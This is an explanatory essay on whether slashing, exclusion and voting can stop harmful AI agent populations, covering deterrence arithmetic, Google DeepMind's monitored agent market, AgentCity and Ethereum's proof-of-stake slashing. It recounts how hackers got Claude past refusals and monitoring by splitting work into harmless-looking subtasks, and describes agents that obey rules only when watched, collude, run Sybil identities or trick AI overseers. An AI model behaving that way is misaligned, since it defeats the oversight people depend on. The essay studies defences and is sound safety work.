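# Collective course-correction in multi-agent systems: whether slashing, exclusion and voting can stop a harmful agent population

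## What it means for a collective to correct its members

Collective course-correction means that a population detects and stops its harmful members through its own rules and members, rather than relying on each member's developer. The members are AI agents, which are programs that plan, act through software tools, look at the result and continue. Most are now built around a large language model. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can switch it off. Agent-level safety tries to make each agent safe on its own by training, testing or restricting it. System-level safety works on the rules, incentives and monitoring under which agents interact, based on the argument that some harms arise only between agents. Collective course-correction is a form of system-level safety that mainly uses slashing, exclusion and voting.

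Suppose 30 of the 100 agents trading on an online marketplace collude, meaning they coordinate to benefit themselves at others' expense. Each of the 30 ships goods that are worse than the listing describes, while the other 29 post glowing reviews, so the 70 honest agents keep buying.

Any correction has four steps (detect, decide, act and prevent return), and a failure at one wastes the work done at the rest. In the marketplace, somebody first has to detect the fraud. A buyer can see one bad parcel, but only someone who can compare all the accounts will see that the same thirty agents keep praising one another. Somebody then has to decide whether the parcel was fraud or an honest mistake, and who was responsible. Next, the marketplace has to act by taking money, cutting off access or cancelling the reviews. Finally, it has to stop the operators behind the thirty accounts from returning, because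 they may register thirty more the next morning.

### Slashing, exclusion and voting

A stake is an asset that a participant deposits and can lose for breaking the rules. Slashing automatically takes part or all of that stake after a proven offence. Exclusion removes an agent from the system or restricts its access, temporarily or permanently. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes three grades of exclusion: confining the agent to low-value dealings under closer scrutiny, removing it for a fixed period, and barring it permanently. In a vote, members choose an outcome by counting their preferences, sometimes giving some members more weight than others.

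Voting belongs to the deciding step, while slashing and exclusion belong to the acting step. None of the three detects offences. A slashing rule, for example, takes effect after an offence has been proven, and the proof has to come from outside the rule.

An experiment in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that a group can vote out its members without detecting any wrongdoing. In each round, every agent must name one other agent for removal, and an agent is removed if it receives a set share of the votes. The agents win if they reduce their number to a set level before the rounds run out. Because the rules don't define any offence, the vote and the removal can both work as designed even when the removed agent has done nothing wrong.

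Preventing a sanctioned agent from returning depends on identifying it, which none of the three instruments does either. A permanent ban on an account keeps out whoever is behind it only as long as the two can be linked. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a sanctioned "Model A" whose developer changes its parameters by 1% and redeploys it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. There is no agreed rule for when a modified agent becomes a new one.

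Deciding on a sanction and carrying it out are also separate steps, and a system can succeed at one but fail at the other. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes a process model that stores norms and their sanctions in one place and the history of sanction decisions, executions and outcomes in another. A marketplace would need something like this history to distinguish first offences from repeat offences.

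### Who does each step

Designers often call a mechanism of this kind "distributed" or "decentralised", which can mislead, because a mechanism may be distributed at one step and central at all the others. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) characterises an enforcement mechanism by the data it observes, how it processes the evidence and the sanctions it imposes. In the paper's simulations, agents file peer reports accusing one another of offences. In most of the designs, a single language model, the verifier, then decides whether the alleged offence took place, and the platform removes the guilty agent. The population therefore controls only the reporting, and anyone who controls or fools the verifier controls the outcome, however many honest agents are watching.

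*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) lets the members decide instead. Agents vote on which contributions to a shared knowledge base to accept, and a central program with no vote carries out every change. The design also includes graduated sanctions for misbehaving agents, but Johnson's simulation did not test them, so its results are evidence about the quality of the voting, not about whether the sanctions stop anyone.

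How much of this is possible depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations accept shared rules, and open environments with no governing authority. The marketplace belongs to the second group, because its owner can close an account but cannot inspect or retrain an agent that belongs to someone else. In an open environment, even closing an account may be impossible, since no party has the authority to issue identities or enforce a shutdown across the whole population.

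Five questions bring these differences out, and they fit a blockchain as well as a simulated market:

1. What counted as an offence?
2. Who could see it?
3. Who decided?
4. What act was supposed to stop it?
5. Could the offender return?

For the marketplace described so far, only the first question has a clear answer (misdescribed goods and reviews posted by arrangement). Buyers see part of the offence, and the other questions are still open. A rule that says "fraudulent sellers forfeit their deposit" would answer the fourth question but would not help with the second, third or fifth.

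### When an offence stops paying

A sanction can stop the agent it punishes, and it can also give every other agent a reason not to cause harm. The method for calculating this deterrent effect comes from the economics of law enforcement, which *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) traces back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

Let an offence bring a gain *g*. With probability *p* the marketplace detects it and takes the offender's stake *S*. An agent that cares only about its average result (economists say "risk-neutral") expects *g* − *pS* from the offence. So the offence fails to pay only if

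*pS* > *g*, or equivalently *S* > *g*/*p*.

Say a fraudulent sale earns 10 and one in five comes to light, so *g* = 10 and *p* = 0.2. Then *S* must exceed 10/0.2 = 50, five times what the fraud earns. If detection falls to one in ten, the figure doubles to 100. (All this lets the offender keep the 10 even when caught. If the marketplace also reverses the sale, a stake above 40 is enough.)

The threshold stays the same for an agent that cheats every round until someone catches it. With a one-in-five chance of being caught each round, the agent lasts five rounds on average and collects 50 before it loses its stake.

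Verifiers also make mistakes, and Polinsky and Shavell show that mistakes in either direction weaken deterrence. Write *a* for the chance that the verifier clears a guilty agent, and *c* for the chance that it convicts an innocent one, given that the agent has come under investigation. If guilty and innocent agents come under investigation equally often, the condition becomes

*p*(1 − *a* − *c*)*S* > *g*.

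With both error rates at 0.1, the stake in the example has to exceed 62.5 instead of 50. Convicting the innocent weakens deterrence as much as letting off the guilty does, because an agent that may lose its stake anyway has less to gain by staying honest. Once the two error rates add up to 1, no stake is large enough to deter harm.

Three assumptions carry the whole calculation, and all of them are shaky for AI agents.

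A penalty can deter an agent directly only if the agent responds to loss. Ye and Steinhardt point out that the classical assumption of rational utility maximisation breaks down for language models. Johnson adds that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent sanctioned in one round may have no record of it in the next. Johnson concludes that sanctions on such agents have to work as access controls enforced by the system rather than as lessons. Penalties can still work partly through the operator, who normally owns the deposit, remembers the loss, and can reconfigure or withdraw the agent. Polinsky and Shavell find that many of their conclusions carry over when the penalty falls on a principal for harm that its agent caused. But this helps only as far as the operator can control what the agent does.

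**The gain is bounded.** A stake of 50 deters a fraud worth 10 but not one worth 1,000, which would require a stake above 5,000. Honest agents would have to lock up that sum too, since nobody knows in advance who will cheat. Fines work only until the offender's wealth runs out, at which point Polinsky and Shavell bring in prison. A marketplace's closest equivalent is exclusion, which, unlike slashing, can stop an agent that is indifferent to losing money. If every offence forfeits the full stake, slashing also gives an agent no further reason to choose a small fraud over a large one.

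**The offence is attributable.** Someone must be able to identify the agent responsible. Idowu and colleagues treat this as the main difficulty with sanctions on AI agents, because coordination can emerge from many agents' behaviour even when no single agent visibly arranged it. Suppose the thirty sellers together make 300 from a joint fraud, but the evidence only implicates the one that shipped the goods. If the group can share the loss, that seller's stake would have to exceed 300/0.2 = 1,500 to make the scheme unprofitable.

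### What "reliably" requires

To reliably stop harmful agents, a mechanism has to miss few offenders, punish few innocent members, and act before the harm is done. Ye and Steinhardt measure the first two with a true-positive rate (the share of rule-breaking agents that the mechanism removes) and a false-positive rate (the share of compliant agents that it removes). Both rates are needed because removing all 100 agents in the marketplace would catch every rule-breaking agent but also remove every compliant one.

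A mechanism that removes 90% of offenders and 10% of innocent agents would remove twenty-seven of the thirty colluders and seven honest agents, which might be acceptable. If only three of the 100 agents are cheats, it removes about three cheats and ten honest agents, so more than three-quarters of the agents removed are innocent. Error rates that look tolerable in a simulation where half the agents are bad can therefore be ruinous in a population where almost all of them behave well.

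Correction also has to come in time, which the deterrence condition does not cover. If all thirty colluders cheat in every round and each lasts the average five rounds before being caught, they still take about 1,500 from the others. That may be tolerable for bad parcels, since the forfeited stakes can compensate the buyers, but leaked data cannot be recalled. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a human can intervene. The possible controls they list include circuit breakers, which automatically slow or halt activity when a measured risk passes a set level. A circuit breaker can limit the damage before anyone knows who is to blame, but it also stops honest agents.

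### A few bad members, a coordinated minority, a harmful majority

If detection relies on peer reports, *p* depends on how many members are in on the offence, whereas the analysis so far has treated it as fixed. Suppose an offence comes to light only when another agent, picked at random, sees it and reports it, and that *p* = 0.2 when all ninety-nine others are willing to report. For a lone cheat, the stake has to exceed 50, as before. With thirty agents colluding, twenty-nine of the ninety-nine possible witnesses keep quiet, *p* drops to about 0.14, and the stake has to exceed about 71. With sixty colluding, it has to exceed about 124. These figures leave out false reports, which colluders can also file against honest agents, raising the rate of wrongful convictions and weakening deterrence further.

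A coordinated minority is therefore a harder problem than the same number of separate cheats, and a single party can be behind it. In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by posing as many participants. Reid and colleagues, who take the idea from a 2002 paper by J. Douceur, describe a single agent that registers several identities and uses them to vouch for one another. All thirty sellers could belong to one operator, who would have thirty votes and thirty sets of reviews and would accept losing an account as a normal part of business.

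Members can also fail together without colluding, because they share a model, a program or a source of information. This is called a correlated failure. Reid and colleagues note that when many agents run from a single specification, one flaw repeats identically across all of them. This undermines voting in particular, because a majority is trustworthy only if the voters judge more or less independently, and seventy honest agents running on the same model may supply far fewer than seventy independent opinions. In Johnson's simulation of 100 agents, sealing each vote until all were in improved precision (the share of accepted contributions that deserved it) by more than 8 percentage points, more than any other component of the design. Sealing votes stops agents from copying one another, but agents with the same flaw can still make the same mistake separately.

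Computer scientists who want a guarantee assume that a faulty member may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different members. This is called a Byzantine fault. Johnson's design is meant for biased or incompetent agents, not Byzantine ones. Protocols designed for Byzantine faults are typically guaranteed to work only while the faulty share of members stays below a fixed limit, often one third.

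A harmful majority can turn the correction procedure against the honest members. If sixty of the 100 agents collude and the marketplace removes members by simple majority vote, the sixty can expel the other forty without breaking any rule. Weighting votes by stake only means that the colluders need a majority of the stake instead of a majority of the agents. Larger deposits do not help either, because the colluders decide whose deposits to take. The honest members can only leave, unless some step is outside the colluders' control, such as a verifier they cannot influence or an owner who can freeze the marketplace.

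## The case for system-level safety and Google DeepMind's market proposal

The argument for system-level safety has three premises: individually safe agents can form an unsafe group, a group can have capabilities that none of its members has, and no overseer can inspect every agent closely enough to rule out either problem. If these premises hold, safeguards have to cover the interactions between agents as well as the agents themselves.

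The first premise has good support, though much of it concerns mistakes rather than misconduct. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) examines the easiest case, where one organisation configures every agent and gives them compatible jobs, and still identifies six ways the group can fail. In a cascading failure, one agent's error becomes the next agent's input. Under conformity bias, agents endorse one another's errors until a shared mistake looks like a consensus. No agent in these examples has committed an offence, so a fine or a ban would be the wrong remedy.

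Harm can also be deliberate. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign. Anderson (2026) describes the method in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The hackers got past the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring by having Claude split the work into subtasks that looked harmless, then giving those subtasks to other Claude agents. In a hypothetical case, one agent might list the software on a company's servers, a second look up known flaws in that software, and a third write a script to test for one of them. Each subtask would look harmless because security departments routinely order such jobs.

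This fits the first premise, except that the harmful purpose came from people rather than from the agents. It is weak evidence for the second, because all the agents ran on Claude and splitting the task overcame a refusal rather than a lack of skill. It supports the third premise best. Anderson points to research by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed against split tasks. Peer reports would probably have failed too, since an agent with one harmless-looking piece has nothing to report. Only someone who could compare the subtasks had a chance of noticing the harmful purpose, and here that was Anthropic. If the hackers had spread the subtasks over several companies' models, nobody could have compared them.

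*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, illustrates the second premise with a financial report. One agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, another analyses the trends, and a coordinating agent assembles a report that none of them could have produced alone. It is less clear how much a group adds beyond the extra computing it uses. Anderson mentions an Anthropic result in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents, once the researchers adjusted for the amount of text the models processed. Anderson predicts that real attacks will gain more from coordination, because many agents can act before the defenders respond.

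As for the third premise, inspecting even one agent thoroughly may be impractical. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent whose memory holds *L* entries, each a whole number from 0 to *B*. To be certain that such an agent is safe, a tester who can only watch its choices needs, in the worst case, at least

(*B* + 1)ᴸ + *L* − 1

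observations. With ten entries of one digit each, that is already just over ten billion. Certainty is a severe standard, and Franco and Gershenson also discuss weaker, probabilistic ones. They add a formal version of the first premise: agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely together.

Governing interactions is easier than governing each agent only if the agents have to go through channels that somebody can watch and block. Without such channels, checking every interaction looks harder than checking every agent, because a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. Tomašev and colleagues propose to build these channels.

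### A network of lesser agents

Most safety methods assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as a single model from a single developer. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that each fall short of AGI on their own. A top model costs too much for most jobs, they reason, so firms will buy cheaper specialised agents and use routing software to send each task to whichever agent does it best. General capability could then build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinating program. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, because people may not recognise patchwork AGI at first.

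The hypothesis is weaker if single models become broadly capable first. One fact supporting it, that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person more than three hours, is already out of date. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that measures this, put one model at 16 hours or more. But the safeguards do not depend on the hypothesis, because agents that trade with one another can collude long before they are generally intelligent.

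The proposal is a market where agents buy and sell services, separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure except through monitored gateways. It has four layers of defence:

- Market design covers identities, deposits, transaction records and circuit breakers.
- Baseline agent safety sets standards that each agent has to meet before it enters, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable off switch.
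- Monitoring and oversight tracks risks continuously and gives human overseers the authority to intervene.
- Regulation adds legal liability, insurance, common standards and limits on how much power any one agent or owner can gather.

The layers don't have to be perfect if they fail for different reasons. If each missed one threat in ten and the misses were independent, only one threat in 10,000 would get past all four. If they all missed the same threats, four layers would do no better than one. Independence is doubtful when related language models do the trading, monitoring and judging, so Anderson recommends choosing monitors from a different model family.

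### One fraud, followed through the market

To trade in this marketplace, each of the thirty colluding sellers from the earlier one would need an identifier in a central directory, which links the agent to the verified legal identity of its owner. Any agent that a seller creates inherits the link. The design therefore needs a central registry from the start, and somebody to check who the owners are. If one company owns all thirty agents, the directory shows this immediately, but thirty shell companies might still hide the common owner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) lists standard agent IDs and registries among the things that still need developing.

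Before accepting high-consequence tasks, each agent deposits a bond with a smart contract, a program that holds and pays out assets by fixed rules. Somebody has to decide which tasks count as high-consequence, and selling an ordinary parcel may not. The proposal doesn't specify how large the bond should be.

Once the fraud begins, it leaves traces in a tamper-resistant log of every transaction. Software searches the trading network for suspicious patterns, such as money moving in circles or supposedly independent agents fixing prices. Thirty accounts that keep praising one another would form a similar pattern. The other agents have no assigned part in this search. The proposal calls for hiding the market's monitoring rules from participants, because an agent that knew the thresholds could stay just below them.

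Meanwhile, a circuit breaker might respond with measures ranging from higher transaction costs or request-rate limits for particular agents to a pause in all non-essential activity. Its triggers include sudden jumps in trading frequency, so a burst of fake sales could set it off, but slow, steady fraud probably would not. After a halt, trading resumes in full only once the anomaly has been analysed, classified and, if necessary, contained.

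An independent AI overseer, the verifier in this design, delivers the verdict. If it finds that a seller acted maliciously or negligently, the smart contract transfers the seller's bond to the injured party or to an insurance pool. No overseer will get every case right. Franco and Gershenson prove that no program can block every version of a given dangerous program without also blocking harmless ones. A more practical worry is that a seller could trick the overseer. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem for AI judges in general and want independent bodies to supply the judges under strict assessment, but someone would then have to choose those bodies and carry out the assessment.

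The market can also revoke an offender's credentials, freeze its staked assets and mark its whole transaction history for investigation. A freeze is easy to undo, so it suits cases the overseer has not yet decided. Revocation works because the central directory controls entry.

All this may stop the seller that shipped the goods, but the other twenty-nine are harder to stop. Human investigators have to reconstruct who did what, and the authors concede that assigning responsibility within a group of agents is difficult. They suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable instead of its individual employees. It is easier to keep an owner from returning with a new agent. The agent would carry the owner's name, so the market could turn it away if its rules bar owners as well as agents.

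The proposal is closer to a centrally policed market than to a population that corrects itself. The agents have no vote on guilt or punishment and are subject to the directory, the monitor and the overseer. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if powerful people or the network of agents itself captured this central system, they could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon. The rules also bind only agents inside the market, which GTG-1002's agents would have had no reason to join.

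The paper proposes the market but reports no experiment, simulation or trial of it, and states that many of the measures still need development.

### AgentCity: agents legislate, people judge

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a more decentralised design for agents with different owners, where no single company can impose rules on all of them. Agents write the working rules, software carries them out, and people judge offences. The system records every economically significant action on a public blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many independent computers, so owners do not have to trust one company's account of events.

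A proposal needs five sponsors, and 60% of the agents must take part in the vote. Each agent has one vote, whatever its stake, and ranks all the options. The winner is the option that does best in head-to-head comparisons. Full rankings also help expose collusion. If several agents submit suspiciously similar rankings, the system flags them and delays proposals that depend on their votes.

The agents vote on what work gets done and on what terms, but they don't decide who is guilty. A monitoring program freezes work that departs from an agent's usual pattern, and a human panel with a quorum of five then decides whether to lift the freeze or order a sanction. The agent's owner bears the sanction and can lose stake. Ruan and Zhang use the deterrence condition from the previous section with one extra factor, the share of the stake that the owner loses. If the panel takes only half the stake,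 deterring the fraud that earns 10 and is caught one time in five requires a stake above 100 instead of 50.

Ruan and Zhang's claim that their numbers make bribing the panel irrational is too strong. They recommend a panel of seven members whose deposits together equal the value of the project at stake. A briber needs five of the seven for a two-thirds majority, which would cost 5/7, or about 71%, of that value. Anyone who stands to gain more than that would still profit from the bribe.

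AgentCity keeps a registry and a trusted judge, but the judge is now a group of people instead of a program. It also depends on four official "clerk" agents that register members, run debates, prepare evidence and turn approved rules into code. Ruan and Zhang assume that the clerks are honest. They admit that small coalitions may escape detection, and that an owner who accepts the losses can keep misbehaving until someone detects it. If the human panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile, the design has no defence.

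Ruan and Zhang plan an experiment with 200 agents in a simulated economy, 15% of them adversarial. Halfway through, they will add a bloc of five agents that submit identical rankings. They predict that the system will identify at least 80% of such blocs within two rounds of voting. They say identical rankings are the easiest kind of collusion to detect, so even a success would reveal little about colluders who vary their votes.

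### Can sanctions work on trained agents?

Critics can object that the DeepMind proposal assumes much of the safety it should provide, because every agent has to be aligned, robust and interruptible before it enters the market. If developers could guarantee that, they would have less need of the market, and if they can't, unsafe agents will pass the entry tests. Séb Krier, a co-author of the paper, accepts in the Cosmos Institute's *of swarms and sand gods* (2026) that dividing work among supervised agents does not remove the need for aligned models. He argues that it avoids relying entirely on the good character of a single model, much as a company does not rely only on its employees being good. That is a fair reply, but it makes system-level safety an addition to agent-level safety rather than a substitute, and the market still needs entry tests that accurately measure agents' safety.

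In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue that behavioural tests cannot certify an agent's virtue. Developers train agents by scoring their behaviour and reinforcing whatever scores well. Suppose two email agents have a rule against disclosing private messages. One always follows the rule. The other follows it whenever someone may be checking, but forwards a private message when nobody is looking and doing so would rescue a stalled negotiation. Somebody is checking in every scored episode, so both agents get the same score and training cannot favour the one that always follows the rule. Disguising the tests does not solve this problem, because disguised tests are scored too.

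This argument concerns what test results can prove, and it does not show how common the second kind of agent is. Baum and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only five showed such a gap. Still, if they are right, the baseline layer cannot provide the certificates that the market needs, which makes the other layers more important.

The same paper also weakens the case for the market's sanctions. Exclusion deters those who care about their future dealings, but Baum and colleagues argue that a trained model has no lasting interests for a ban to harm. Sanctions for a bad collective outcome also weaken as more agents contribute to it, because no single agent's conduct decides the result. Mutual observation becomes less complete as the population grows. An agent that can watch ten others covers about a tenth of a population of 100 but only a hundredth of a population of 1,000. A trained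 AI judge doesn't solve this, because it has its own blind spots, which capable agents can learn.

*Institutional AI* (2026) is far more optimistic. It argues that correctly set sanctions make compliance every agent's best choice, whatever the agent's internal preferences. This holds only if detection is reliable enough and the agent responds to its payoffs, and Baum and colleagues doubt both conditions. A second paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), evaluates the approach on collusion in a simulated market.

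Their alternative is to make violations impossible by placing fixed, checkable constraints on the interfaces, protocols and shared resources through which agents connect. In the email example, the mail system would block the private message whatever the agent had learned. Tomašev and colleagues already include some constraints of this kind, such as tying each agent's permissions to its registered role. But such constraints cover only what somebody can specify in advance. Baum and colleagues accept that misleading framing and some forms of manipulation need to be judged case by case. A seller's flattering description of poor goods is an offence of this kind, so a market could block theft by design and still need a judge for fraud.

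A penalty can still work through an agent's owner, because licensing and liability bind people, though not trained models, as Baum and colleagues note. Both designs depend on penalizing owners, AgentCity most openly, but this fails when owners cannot be identified or have nothing to lose.

A badly designed sanction can do damage even when it reaches the right owner. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026), a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues for the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that agent societies need institutions that make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, rather than more punishment. It lists cascades of punishment and failures of repair among the dangers. The DeepMind market does well on some of these criteria, because its circuit breakers are graded and halted agents can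 resume. Its bond rule does worse, because malice and negligence both forfeit the bond and the proposal describes no appeal. A seller that mislabelled one parcel by accident could therefore lose as much as a fraudster.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call for tests that vary the enforcement system as well as the models, tasks and group make-up. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions. For the DeepMind market, that would mean running it with the same sellers, with and without bonds, then doing the same for the overseer and the circuit breakers, and counting the frauds and wrongful penalties in each version.

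## Slashing in practice: Ethereum's proof of stake

The DeepMind market and AgentCity both need somebody to judge guilt, and neither has yet faced a real attacker. Ethereum, a public blockchain, has been slashing misbehaving members since 2020. It doesn't need a judge because it slashes for very few offences, all of which leave signed proof.

The members are validators, which are accounts with a signing key and a stake of at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. One operator may run thousands of them. In spring 2026 Ethereum had over 900,000 active validators with a combined stake of about 38.6 million ETH, according to CryptoNinjas' *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush*. Votes count in proportion to stake, which prevents the simplest Sybil attack, where an operator splits one deposit among many accounts to gain voting power.

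Every twelve seconds (a "slot"), the protocol picks one validator to propose a block of transactions. In every epoch of 32 slots, each validator also signs a vote on which chain of blocks is the right one. The vote links an earlier checkpoint, the source, to a later one, the target, and each checkpoint marks the start of an epoch. When validators with two thirds of the stake sign the same link from an accepted source, its target becomes provisionally accepted too. It becomes final once another such link connects it to the next epoch's checkpoint. Ethereum's software will not reverse a final block, so a seller can safely ship goods once the payment is in one.

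Offchain Labs' *Slashing*, documentation for one of the programs that run validators, lists three slashable acts:

- proposing two different blocks for the same slot
- signing two different votes for the same target epoch (a double vote)
- signing a vote that encloses another, as a link from epoch 9 to epoch 12 encloses one from 10 to 11 (a surround vote)

In each case the evidence is a pair of signed messages. The test for votes, which eth2book's *Part 3* reproduces from Ethereum's code, only compares the two votes and their epoch numbers, so nobody has to decide what the validator intended. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) explains that any other validator that holds both messages can submit them as proof. The penalty follows automatically once the signatures are verified.

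A false accusation fails because nobody can forge the accused validator's signature. Unlike the thirty colluding sellers in the earlier marketplace, colluding validators can't frame an honest rival. But a test like this wouldn't catch the sellers' fraud, because a flattering description of poor goods doesn't contradict anything else the seller has signed.

### Why conflicting decisions expose a third of the validators

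Buterin and Griffith introduced the two voting offences in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017). They chose these offences so that Ethereum cannot finalise two conflicting checkpoints unless validators with at least a third of the stake have each provably committed at least one offence.

If 300 validators have equal stakes, a link needs 200 signatures. If two conflicting links each get 200, at least 100 validators must have signed both, because there are 400 signatures and only 300 validators.

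We still have to show that signing both links is always an offence. If their targets are in the same epoch, signing both is a double vote.

Suppose instead that the two final checkpoints are in different epochs. One branch finalises its checkpoint for epoch 10 with a link from 10 to 11, and the other finalises a later checkpoint. The second branch must have reached that checkpoint through a series of links starting before epoch 10, where the branches parted. If any of those links landed on epoch 10 or 11, at least 100 validators cast double votes. If none did, one link must have skipped both epochs, say from 9 to 12. That link and the link from 10 to 11 each have 200 signatures, so at least 100 validators signed both and cast a surround vote.

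This property is called accountable safety, and *Combining GHOST and Casper* mentions a version of the proof that researchers checked by computer. It gives the signing keys of the guilty, without any investigation into who planned the attack. In the marketplace, by contrast, the evidence implicated only the seller that shipped the goods. (The count assumes that both branches use the same list of validators. Ethereum needs extra rules for changes in membership.)

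### What a third, a half and two thirds of the stake can do

An attacker who controls 100 of the 300 validators can finalise two conflicting branches if they can also split the network. If the 200 honest validators are split into two groups of 100 that cannot communicate, the attacker can sign one branch with the first group and the other with the second. Each branch then has 200 signatures, enough to finalise it, and all 100 of the attacker's validators have signed contradictory votes.

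With 101 of the 300 validators, the attacker can stop Ethereum from finalising blocks just by staying silent, because the other 199 fall short of the two thirds needed. Silence isn't slashable, since it looks the same as a power cut. Ethereum instead has an "inactivity leak", which gradually drains the stakes of absent validators until the active ones again hold two thirds. The leak applies whatever the reason for the absence, so it also drains honest validators that have lost their connection.

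A majority of 151 validators can decide which branch grows, because validators build on the branch with the most support and the majority can always provide it. It can leave out particular transactions or refuse to build on other validators' blocks without signing two conflicting messages. It cannot finalise blocks alone, but if it also leaves the honest validators' votes out of its blocks, they will appear absent and the inactivity leak will drain their stake instead of the majority's. The majority's share of the total stake can then rise towards two thirds.

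With 200 validators, the attacker no longer needs anyone else's signature to finalise a chain. It can exclude whatever it likes from that chain, again without committing a slashable offence. It could also finalise two conflicting chains, but whether it would lose its stake for that depends on people it does not control.

### Penalties that grow with the number of offenders

Ethereum's *Electra* specification, part of the May 2025 Pectra upgrade, sets the current penalties. A slashed validator immediately loses 1/4096 of its stake, or about 0.008 ETH for a stake of 32 ETH, and has to leave the validator set. The rest of the stake stays locked for about 36 days, while the validator keeps losing small amounts for missed votes. These losses total about 0.05 ETH, according to *Beyond the Basics*, a guide from the staking company Figment.

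The serious penalty comes halfway through, after 18 days. The protocol adds up all the stake belonging to validators slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. If this is a share *s* of the total stake, the validator loses

stake × min(3*s*, 1).

If 1% of the stake is involved, a validator with 32 ETH loses 3%, or 0.96 ETH. If a third is involved, it loses everything. eth2book's *Part 2* explains that the penalty scales this way because an isolated offence poses little threat to the chain, while a mass offence may be an attempt to finalise conflicting blocks. The multiplier is 3 because such an attempt takes at least a third of the stake.

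Pectra changed the penalties in small cases far more than in large ones. Before Pectra, the initial penalty was 1/32 of the stake, and the code rounded the later penalty down to whole ether. The following losses are for a 32 ETH validator and exclude losses from missed votes.

| Share of all stake slashed in the period | Before Pectra | Since Pectra |
|---|---|---|
| One validator alone | 1 ETH | 0.008 ETH |
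| 1% | 1 ETH | 0.97 ETH |
| 5% | 5 ETH | 4.81 ETH |
| One third | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

The same upgrade raised the largest stake that earns rewards in one validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate, a validator of that size would have lost 64 ETH at once for a single mistake. It now loses 0.5 ETH. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, a research post written before the change, looked for ways to reduce this risk while still punishing large validators.

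No later upgrade has changed these penalties. Ethereum's *Fulu* specification, for the Fusaka upgrade of December 2025, does not change the slashing functions. The next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, was still on test networks in late November 2026 and had no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

The correlation penalty partly solves the problem that a group of offenders can split the cost of getting caught. On Ethereum, each additional offender raises the penalty for all the others. A group with a share *s* of the stake, up to one third, loses 3*s*² of the total, so a group twice as large loses four times as much. This works because a double vote is dangerous only when many validators join in. A market for AI agents could not copy it directly, because one agent can do serious harm on its own, and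 a fine of about $20 would not stop it.

Ethereum also doesn't keep an offender out. Under the specification, a key that has left can never become active again, even with a new deposit, but its owner can create another key and deposit another 32 ETH, because the protocol doesn't record who owns which key. The owner must also wait in the entry queue, which CryptoNinjas put at up to two months in spring 2026. The new deposit and the wait are a reasonable safeguard against small offenders, but a rich attacker could return.

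### The record, and the slashings of 10 September 2025

Between 2020 and September 2025, Ethereum slashed fewer than 500 of 1.2 million validators, about 0.04%, according to Unlock Blockchain's *DeFi Infrastructure*. That is far too few for anyone to have finalised conflicting checkpoints, because doing so would have exposed a third of the stake to slashing.

The low figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. It would look the same if slashing deterred hundreds of attackers, if nobody ever tried, or if many offences went unnoticed. One academic paper claimed that many did go unnoticed in Ethereum's early years. A reply, *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, reports that its author and others could not verify the claim, and sets out to debunk one alleged case using the stored blocks. Outsiders can settle this kind of dispute because the votes are public.

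Slashing usually catches operator mistakes, as it did on 10 September 2025, when 39 validators belonging to the staking company Ankr were slashed. Ankr ran them through SSV, a system that divides the work of one validator among several operators. According to SSV Network's timeline (2025), its staff detected the slashings at 13:17 UTC and had confirmed by 13:25 that all 39 validators came from one group of operators. They contacted Ankr at 13:38, and Ankr had shut the operators down by 13:45. Two hours later, Ankr confirmed that it had mistakenly run a second copy of the validators outside SSV during maintenance.

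Two copies of a validator running with the same key can easily commit an offence. Each receives slightly different messages from the network, so they may sign different votes for the same epoch, and anyone can then submit the two votes as evidence. Validator programs guard against this with a database of past votes, but a database on one machine doesn't include votes signed on another.

The evidence points to an error. SSV blamed the operators and had an interest in clearing its own software, but EthStaker (2025), a community group for people who run validators, also blamed operator error, though it linked to SSV's account. Unlock Blockchain's *Ethereum Hit by Rare Mass Slashing, 39 Validators Penalized* likewise found no malice, and reported that another company, Allnodes, had accidentally created duplicates during a migration. An attack would also have made no sense, because 39 validators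 are about 0.004% of the total and finalising a conflicting branch takes a third.

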